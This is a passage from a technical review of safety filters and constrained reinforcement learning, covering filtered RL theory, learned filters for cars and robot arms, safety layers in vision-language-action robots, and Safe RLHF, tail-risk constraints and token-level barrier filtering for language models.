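*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that a safety filter doesn't have to reduce a policy's final performance. Researchers have often assumed that a filter limits what a policy can learn, because the agent can't try unsafe actions and a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep triggering it.

Oh and colleagues start with a stricter problem than the constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximizes expected reward, but the probability of ever entering a failure state must be zero. They define a second problem with no constraint, in which the filter $\phi$ is part of the environment. When the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment carries out $\phi(s,a)$ and returns the reward for $\phi(s,a)$ rather than for $a$.

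The theorem makes three claims about this filtered problem:

1. The system stays in the largest safe set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered problem, then running it through the same filter earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

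The third claim holds because a perfect filter leaves every safe action alone, so any safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The filter also makes every other policy act safely, so none of them can beat the best safe policy. The best achievable return is therefore the same in both problems.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Its most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every action that could lead out of the largest safe set and no others. Hsu and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with this paper, acknowledge that computing such a filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest.

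An overcautious filter can reduce performance. With a three-step horizon, the warehouse robot can never accelerate beyond 2 m/s, so training cannot teach it to work faster. The theorem also covers only the eventual result, so learning could still be slower with a filter.

The experiments used the Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium on two simplified tasks. In one, it drove to a fixed goal past four fixed pillars. In the other, it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Oh and colleagues first learned a value function and a fallback policy with the discounted reachability method, then built two filters from them. The value-based filter relied on the value function's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came safely to a stop.

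They trained the task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, with each filter in place. The baselines were CPO and an unfiltered SAC agent whose episode ended at the first violation. They ran each method five times and made the main comparison after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On the goal task, both filtered policies matched the return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO's return was much lower and reached the same level only after much longer training. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and achieved a clearly higher return than the others. A filter can't raise the best possible return, so the unfiltered agent had probably learned a suboptimal policy. Blocking crashes may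 have helped by concentrating the agent's experience on useful driving.

These results support the theorem, but two tasks with fixed obstacles are an easy test. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The filter had to learn in a simulator first, probably with some accidents, so this approach still needs unsafe exploration but moves much of it into the simulator. Once trained, one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the machine and the failure conditions stay the same.

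### Statistical guarantees for learned filters

As with neural barriers, the proof no longer applies once a network approximates the value function. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that these methods need many samples and that a network may forget what it learned earlier, so safety is especially hard to guarantee while the machine is still learning.

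One response is to add a margin for the network's error. Kim and colleagues set this margin before deployment, using conformal prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts it while the machine runs. Its filter works on camera images that another network has compressed.

Before each action, the network predicts how safe it will be. One step later, the filter recomputes that value from the new observation. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, the filter records an error and updates a number $\alpha_t$ that controls the margin:

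$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer will tolerate, and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a wider margin. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each accurate prediction raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the error rate over 1,000 steps is within about 1.7 percentage points of 20%.

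This guarantee covers only the network's predictions about its own later estimates, and it doesn't limit collisions. If the network and the margin function both miss an obstacle, the predictions can look accurate until the crash. The guarantee also doesn't certify the backup policy, which is just the safest one the network has learned. Huriot and colleagues therefore call it a soft guarantee.

They tested the filter on Safety-Gymnasium's harder goal task for Car, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The task policy had trained without a filter. The table gives averages per run:

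| Policy | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Filter with a fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive filter, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive filter, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The strictest adaptive filter allowed a seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed filter, without using the backup policy much more. But the count of unsafe steps came from the same learned value function the filter was built on, so a count of actual collisions would be better evidence. Both kinds of filter also reduced the number of goals the car reached by roughly 80% or more, which shows that a learned filter can fall far short of the perfect one in the theorem, at least when the task policy hasn't been trained with the filter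 in place.

In a simpler simulation, a car had to steer around two obstacles while random disturbances changed its speed, its steering or both. The adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one in all four conditions. With both disturbances, the adaptive filter averaged 2.4 unsafe steps out of about 600 and the fixed one averaged 3.4, so the advantage was modest.

### Human drivers behind a learned filter

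*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned filter on 83 volunteers in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. They drove a BMW race car around the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals, against one slower opponent. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as a failure.

The researchers had no equations for the simulated car, so they learned a value function $Q(x,u)$ that rates each action directly. Its input had 133 numbers, including recent speeds, tyre slip and the position of the nearest opponent. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks on one computer. The filter then chose the action closest to the driver's that satisfied

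$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\,V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the value of the best action and $\gamma$ is now a setting that limits how fast safety may decline. If $V$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the filter permits any action with a value of at least 9. This is a control barrier condition that doesn't need a model of the car.

The volunteers formed three groups of 25 to 29, balanced by driving and gaming experience. One group had this smooth filter, another had a last-resort filter that used the same network but took over completely when the value reached zero, and the third had no help. Everyone was told they might receive AI assistance, to control for a placebo effect. The study measured failures per minute, how much the filter changed each driver's inputs, and how jerkily the car moved. The drivers also answered questions about their experience.

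The smooth filter made driving safer and more satisfying than driving with no help, without reducing the drivers' sense of control or comfort. It also improved control, comfort and satisfaction compared with the last-resort filter, and was at least as safe. Princeton University's account of the study also reports less jerk and smoother inputs. Both filters used the same network, so the difference must come from how they intervened. The groups were fairly small, so a small loss of control or comfort could have gone undetected.

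The study is good evidence that a learned filter can cope with unpredictable people, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Lidard and colleagues trained and evaluated the filter in the same simulator, on one track in ideal weather, so they didn't test how it would handle a real car that behaves differently from the simulated one. They acknowledge that any formal guarantee depends on the learned function being a valid barrier, which they did not try to prove.

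### Checking the network before trusting it

Statistical theory can bound a learned filter's failure rate if the machine faces situations from the same distribution as in training. A stronger guarantee is possible when there is a model to check the network against. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle". The policy may suggest how to reach safety, but a separate supervisor has to verify the suggestion before the machine relies on it.

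In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, the rollout-based filter used the same learned fallback as the value-based filter but had no violations, because it simulated the fallback before approving any action. If the fallback is poor, more simulations fail and the car has to brake more often, but the filter still blocks unsafe actions. If the model is uncertain, the filter has to simulate every disturbance within the assumed bounds, which makes it more cautious.

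The guarantee then depends on the model, the disturbance bounds and the terminal safe set rather than on the network. This works well when engineers can accurately simulate the robot's motion and the robot is safe when it stops. It helps less when there is no reliable model of the machine, which is when learning the value function from experience was most attractive.

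## Safety for robots run by general-purpose models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. The same model can put a bowl on a cabinet or fetch a cup, depending on the instruction. Safe RL can be applied to this kind of general-purpose AI because sensors can measure a robot's position and designers can count its accidents. But a robot that takes open-ended instructions also faces dangers that nobody listed in advance.

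### How a language model comes to move an arm

Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text. They then fine-tune it to copy the actions in recordings of robots doing tasks, often under a person's remote control, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Some VLAs produce movements as tokens, the units in which language models write text. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) explains. With either method, each action for a typical arm is seven numbers: three for the hand's velocity, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

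A model learns little about danger from copying demonstrations, because a two-centimetre error can count the same in training whether it makes the robot miss a bowl or knock over a glass. RL can teach the difference, but the survey points out that unsafe exploration with a robot has physical consequences, unlike a bad sentence from a chatbot.

### Fine-tuning under a cost limit

The Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium applied the constrained Markov decision process to VLAs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, started from a model called SPOC, which had learned by imitation, and fine-tuned it with a Lagrangian method. The reward now depends on the instruction, and the cost counts several kinds of unsafe event:

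- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner;
- hitting something the robot saw earlier but can no longer see;
- damaging fragile objects next to the one it is picking up;
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

Training used simulated homes from a set of 150,000 and lasted 15 million steps for the simpler tasks and 25 million for fetching. The main baseline, FLaRe, also fine-tunes with RL but rewards only task success. A second version of FLaRe subtracts a fixed penalty for unsafe events. The table gives the success rate and average cost per episode.

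| Training | Finding an object | Picking it up | Finding and fetching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its average success rate was about 3 percentage points higher. This is a much better result than the Lagrangian methods had on Safety Gym, where becoming safer meant losing most of the reward. One likely reason is that collisions make household tasks harder to complete. The *SafeVLA* project page describes a baseline robot that scattered billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly rammed a drawer on its way to picking up a bowl.

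The cost limit is lenient, though. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the cost that FLaRe had reached by the end of training, so it depends on how unsafely FLaRe behaved. A robot that averages eight violations per fetching episode meets such a limit, but few people would want that robot at home. None of the listed events involves hurting a person.

The variety of the training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same method in simple one-room scenes without the deliberate hazards, its safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly higher than that of FLaRe with a fixed penalty. As in Safety Gym, the robot learned to avoid the dangers it had encountered in training.

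Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots impossible tasks. FLaRe kept trying and had an average cost of 71.7, while SafeVLA's cost was 2.2 because it usually stopped moving after a while, which is valuable behavior in a household robot. Their broader claim that safety is largely decoupled from task success is less convincing, because SafeVLA's cost still had a correlation of −0.18 with success in ordinary episodes. They dismissed this correlation because its p-value of 0.014 missed their 1% threshold, but it would have passed the more usual 5% threshold.

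*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a learned reachability value. Training maximizes reward in states from which the robot can still stay safe, and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the safety of what the camera shows, so nobody has to label costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, the method's cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

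### A barrier around the model's output

Retraining a large model is expensive, and an owner may not have access to its weights. A safety filter needs only the model's proposed actions, but it also needs to know where the obstacles are, and a VLA receives images rather than coordinates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, bridged that gap with a system called AEGIS:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
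2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras turn its outline into a cloud of points in space.
3. The program discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
4. A control barrier function based on the distance between the ellipsoids corrects any action that would bring them together too fast.

The first step makes the filter usable, because a purely geometric filter would treat the cup that the robot is supposed to pick up as an obstacle. The correction itself takes about a third of a millisecond, or less than 2% of each control cycle.

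AEGIS was tested on a simulated arm in 1,600 episodes, with obstacles near the target or directly in the way. On its own, the underlying VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes. With AEGIS, it avoided them in 68.9%. Its task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid the target.

The success rate also counts tasks completed after a collision, so the two averages only narrow the share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free to between 36.4% and 67.5%. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) uses this share, called safe task success, as its objective, and it is the more useful measure.

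Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand will never hit the obstacle if the vision-language model has picked the right object and the ellipsoid encloses it. The robot still had collisions in 31% of episodes. The system sometimes misidentified the obstacle, misjudged its position or discarded too many of its points. It also protected only the hand, so the elbow could hit something. The filter can therefore calculate a positive barrier value even when the arm collides.

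The filter can also push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the VLA may not recover. On the longest tasks, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 16.5% to 59.8%, but the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses this problem by training the VLA on more diverse demonstrations. *VLPSA* (2026) treats the VLA's next few actions as a path that the filter should follow as closely as safety allows, so that separate corrections don't gradually pull the arm away from the plan. Its filter covers the robot's whole body and any objects it has picked up.

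### Failures that are hard to write as a distance

An engineer can write a formula for the distance between two ellipsoids much more easily than one for when a bag of sweets is about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a system to recognize such failures from images.

Like SafeDreamer, their method first trains a world model, which here compresses each camera image into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. People label images in which something has already gone wrong, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to be negative for those and positive for the rest. The method then applies the reachability equation to latent states:

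$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\,\ell(z),\;\; \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the world model's prediction after action $a$. RL finds an approximate solution inside the world model, so this part of training spills nothing. In use, the filter switches to a learned backup action if $V(z')$ is below a threshold.

The value function gives earlier warning than the classifier. In one simulated run, a robot reached for a green block between two red ones and pushed the red ones over. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, after they had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

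The unfiltered policy toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs. The latent filter reduced this to 20%, and the robot picked up the green block safely in all the other runs. A filter based on a constrained Markov decision process, with the same world model, reduced it to 28% at one risk threshold. A stricter threshold reduced it to 22%, but the robot then failed to finish 70% of its runs. The difference between 28% and 20% is only four runs and could easily be chance. The latent filter's clearer advantage is that it didn't keep the robot from finishing its task.

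Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They deliberately trained a bad policy, which lifted the bag by its closed end and spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a good policy. Neither policy was a VLA, but the filter also corrected a person steering the arm by remote control.

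The filter still worked when the Skittles bag was green or purple, but it failed to prevent spills with two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The world model recognized a similar-looking bag but had not learned how it moves. The model also needs examples of failures before it can predict them, and 150 of the 1,300 training recordings were demonstrations that spilled sweets on the table. Spilling Skittles is harmless, but researchers cannot safely collect examples of a robot spilling scalding coffee on people. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function mean the filter has no formal guarantee.

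### The layers in Google DeepMind's robots

Google DeepMind uses a model to judge what is appropriate and simpler controllers to prevent physical accidents. Its researchers call the first part semantic safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) defines it as the many common-sense rules that are hard to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. The *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) report describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and triggers low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed.

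The July 2026 release separates the layers more clearly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the task and sends the VLA instructions. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and requests human help when uncertain. In a model card for the version that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends adding hardware safety mechanisms and low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force.

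This arrangement resembles a safety filter because a capable but unreliable model proposes actions that other components can stop. But the semantic layer comes with no proof of safety, and it did poorly in tests in 2025. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model in Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's physical limits, physics and images together. Those models are now old, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. The new model halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear.

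A robot's ability to stop for people is still a research feature. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier 1.5 models, warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Speed is part of the difficulty, because small models and models with less time to think usually did worse in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the paper on ASIMOV-2.0. A robot therefore needs a fast, simple controller for emergencies even if its reasoning model has excellent judgement.

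### Carrying a full cup past a person

Suppose someone asks a robot to carry a full cup of coffee across a room, past a person at a desk. The hazards need different kinds of protection:

| Hazard | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The arm or body hits the person | A geometric filter that tracks the person |
| The cup hits a door frame | A geometric filter that treats the cup as part of the robot |
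| The cup tilts too far | A limit on its angle, once a model has recognized that the cup is full |
| The coffee sloshes out | A limit on acceleration, or a latent filter trained on similar spills |
| The cup passes over an open laptop | Understanding that liquid would ruin the laptop |
| A child reaches for the cup | Understanding what the child is about to do and that the coffee is hot |
| The person holds out a hand for the cup | Understanding that the robot may now come closer |

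AEGIS would handle this scene badly, because it picks a single obstacle and would have to choose between the person and the laptop.

The hazards also interact. Suppose the cup is 8 centimetres wide, the coffee is 1 centimetre below the rim, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. If the robot brakes steadily at $a$ metres per second squared and keeps the cup upright, the coffee rises at the front by about $4a/9.8$ centimetres. It spills once $a$ exceeds roughly 2.5, or at a lower $a$ if it sloshes. Braking at 2.5, the robot needs 20 centimetres to stop. If the person pushes back their chair and leaves only 15 centimetres, the robot hits them at that rate of braking. Braking twice as hard stops it in 10 centimetres but throws coffee towards the person.

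A collision filter would brake hard, which is right if the cup holds cold water but possibly wrong if it holds scalding coffee. It would be better for the robot to slow down before reaching the desk, because at half a metre per second it could stop gently within 5 centimetres. A reasoning model that recognizes a full cup and a person who may move could choose that speed, and a simple filter could then enforce it. But if the reasoning model misclassifies the full cup as empty, the filter will enforce the wrong limit.

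### Long tasks, unfamiliar homes and unpredictable people

The AEGIS episodes lasted at most 15 seconds, or about 28 seconds for the longest tasks, whereas Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks of several minutes. The chance of a collision grows with the length of the task. If each stage of a task were as likely to be free of collisions as an AEGIS episode, and the stages were independent, a robot would complete ten stages without a collision only 2.4% of the time. The true figure should be better in real homes, which have fewer obstacles placed deliberately in the robot's path, but nobody has measured it.

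Researchers have only partly tested these methods in unfamiliar homes. Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in their simulated homes, and SafeVLA generally remained much safer than FLaRe had been under normal conditions. With new colours, however, its safety cost for picking up objects was nearly five times as high. They demonstrated only the pick-up task on a real robot, and other models first converted the camera images into object positions. Hu and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm in two tasks. Neither trial tested a robot working for weeks in an unfamiliar home.

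Few of the experiments involve people. SafeVLA's costs cover objects and the robot itself, AEGIS avoided everyday objects on a table, and nobody was next to the Skittles bag. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) has since taken up that problem. Google DeepMind tests whether its model notices people and stops, but stopping is easier than working safely beside them. A robot that helps someone out of a chair or hands them a hot drink has to stay close even when that person moves unexpectedly, and it couldn't do the job if it had to halt whenever anyone came near.

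## Constraints and filters applied to language models

Several safe RL techniques have been applied to language models, including training under a safety constraint, control barrier functions, reachability filters and shields. Each needs a state, a way to predict the next state, and a definition of "unsafe". For a robot, prediction is usually the hard part, while the definition of "unsafe" can be as simple as a distance below half a metre. For text, the result of adding a word is perfectly predictable, but no sensor can measure whether the sentence is harmful. Many of the methods therefore use a trained classifier to judge harm, so their guarantees apply to the classifier's score rather than to harm itself.

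| Method | State | Dynamics | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under a cost limit | The prompt | None, because one answer ends the episode | Answers with a learned cost above zero |
| Filtering each token | The text so far | Adding a token | Text that a classifier scores below zero |
| Recovery guardrail | A text description of the situation | A simulator, such as a road or a shop | Measured failures, such as a collision |
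| Rules for tool calls | The calls made so far | Adding a call | Sequences that break a written rule |

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and an RL algorithm trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But a single preference combines judgments about how helpful and how harmful each answer is. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so the person comparing them has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

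*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from the Peking University group behind Safety-Gymnasium, had crowdworkers judge answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They checked each answer for 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers on each quality. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

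The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C$. For a prompt $x$ and two answers, the cost model predicts

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ is more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score difference of 2 means people would call the higher-scoring answer more harmful about 88% of the time. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point, so unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below.

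This fits the constrained Markov decision process closely. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, the language model is the policy, and $R$ and $C$ supply the reward and the cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote the strictest possible requirement, $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer to every prompt. They considered this too hard for RL to guarantee and settled for an average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le -d.$$

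A positive $d$ imposes a safety margin. The training algorithm was Safety Gym's PPO-Lagrangian, according to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents the group's preference data, had already applied this algorithm to a language model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later extended the method to models that also handle images.

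Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data. On the test prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which normally corresponds to being preferred in about 89% of comparisons with the original.

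They also tried subtracting the cost from the reward, using seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the best weights did worse than the adjustable penalty. This result agrees with Ray and colleagues' earlier argument against fixed penalties for robots, though *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has since proposed a fixed penalty again.

These were good results for 2023, but the trained model's safety depends on the cost model. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe, so it misclassified about one in seven.

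### How an average hides a very harmful answer

Suppose a model writes twenty answers. Nineteen are harmless and have a cost of −1 each, while one gives instructions for making a weapon and has a cost of 19. The harmless answers offset the harmful one, so the average cost is (−19 + 19) / 20 = 0 and the model meets a limit of zero.

Safety Gym also limited the average cost, but its costs could never be negative, so careful steps couldn't cancel out a collision. When a language model's safe answers are given negative costs, they can offset harmful ones, so an average limit alone doesn't usefully restrict the share of harmful answers or how harmful they are.

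The cost also comes from comparisons, so it reflects how confidently people would call one answer worse than another rather than how much damage an answer would do. A crude insult that everyone recognizes as harmful could get a higher cost than a subtle error in medical advice that kills someone.

### Limits on confidence and on the tail

One possible improvement is to make sure that the average really is below the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model under a pessimistic version of the cost limit and then test it on $m$ prompts they had set aside. They release it only if

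$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le 0,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the test, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence level. Otherwise the algorithm reports that it has found no solution.

Suppose the average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the required confidence is 90%, which makes $t$ about 1.28. With 4,000 test prompts, the left side is −0.2 + 0.10 = −0.10, and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts, the left side is just above zero, so the same model fails for lack of evidence.

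HC-RLHF is meant to produce an unsafe model at most 10% of the time, and it produced none in 30 trials. That result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, which is just enough to support the 10% limit. The experiment counted a model as unsafe only if its average cost exceeded a set limit, so a model that gave nineteen harmless answers and one terrible one could pass if its average stayed within that limit. The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and people trying to break a chatbot look for unusual prompts.

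A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses the terrible answer directly. CVaR is the average cost of the worst cases, such as the 5% of answers with the highest cost. In the example of twenty answers, the average cost is 0, but the CVaR at the 5% level is 19. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the equivalent for rewards, where training improves the worst fraction of answers to each prompt.

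Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, go further and compare whole distributions of cost. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of answers from the trained model and from a reference model, then compares them rank by rank. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

$Q_\theta(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of the trained model's answers do not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the same for the reference model. The designer chooses the weights $w$ and the required improvement $\kappa$. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a limit based on CVaR.

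They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and counted the answers that the cost model rated safe. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a separate prompt set. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | Answers rated safe | HarmBench comparisons with Safe RLHF, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 55% | not reported for this order; Safe RLHF won 68.1% |
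| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% |

With CVaR weights, the share of answers rated unsafe fell from 7% to 3%. The worst answers had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, but the average cost was higher, which shows that a limit on the average can miss the tail. The model also scored lower than Safe RLHF's on helpfulness, as measured by the reward model. Exponential weights gave nearly the same safety with no clear loss of helpfulness.

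The same cost model was used to train and evaluate these systems, which probably inflates their results. The HarmBench comparison used an independent judge, and there the advantage of CVaR weights was smaller than the variation between runs. The constraint also adds up the ranks where the new model is better without subtracting those where it is worse. It therefore guarantees lower risk only if no rank gets worse, which it does not enforce.

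*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim. Its method, InferenceGuard, searches for a safe answer while the model writes, without changing the trained model. As in Sauté RL, the state includes the remaining cost budget. If the budget is 10 and the text so far has used 7, a continuation with a cost of 4 receives an enormous penalty. Costs can't be negative here, so a harmless sentence doesn't restore any of the budget.

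The ideal solution to this problem provably stays within the budget with probability one. The actual search only approximates that solution. Its safety rate was 91.04% on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. "Almost surely" therefore describes the proof much better than the software, and the proof takes the cost function as given. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation.

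### Filtering one token at a time

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, drawing one, adding it to the text and starting again. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a control barrier function into this loop. The text so far is the state $x$, and a classifier supplies the barrier value $h(x)$. The filter permits a token $t$ only if

$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\,h(x),$$

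where $x \oplus t$ is the text with the token added and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score has to fall. They used an existing classifier of the sentiment of tweets and defined $h$ as its score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". Positive text was a convenient substitute for safe text.

Suppose the text is "The hotel room was clean and", with a score of 0.60, and $\gamma$ is 0.4. One token choice goes as follows:

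1. The language model proposes five possible next words with the probabilities in the table.
2. The classifier scores the text with each word added.
3. The filter rejects every word that would bring the score below 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24.
4. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.60, so the filter divides each by 0.60.
5. The program draws a word from the new probabilities.

| Next word | Original probability | Score with the word added | New probability |
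|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| small | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| quiet | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| smelled | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0 |
| cheap | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

If the program draws "cheap", the score falls to 0.30 and the next threshold is 0.12. A plain blocklist, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, would have rejected only "smelled". The barrier also rejects "small" because it lowers the score too quickly, just as a robot's filter limits the robot's speed before it reaches the wall.

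Miyaoka and Inoue proved in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) that this rescaling changes the model's probabilities as little as the constraint allows. They tested the filter with Llama 3 8B on 50 openings from Reddit posts and had another language model grade the results.

| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
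| Blocklist ($\gamma = 0$) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| Barrier, $\gamma = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| Barrier, $\gamma = 1$ | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

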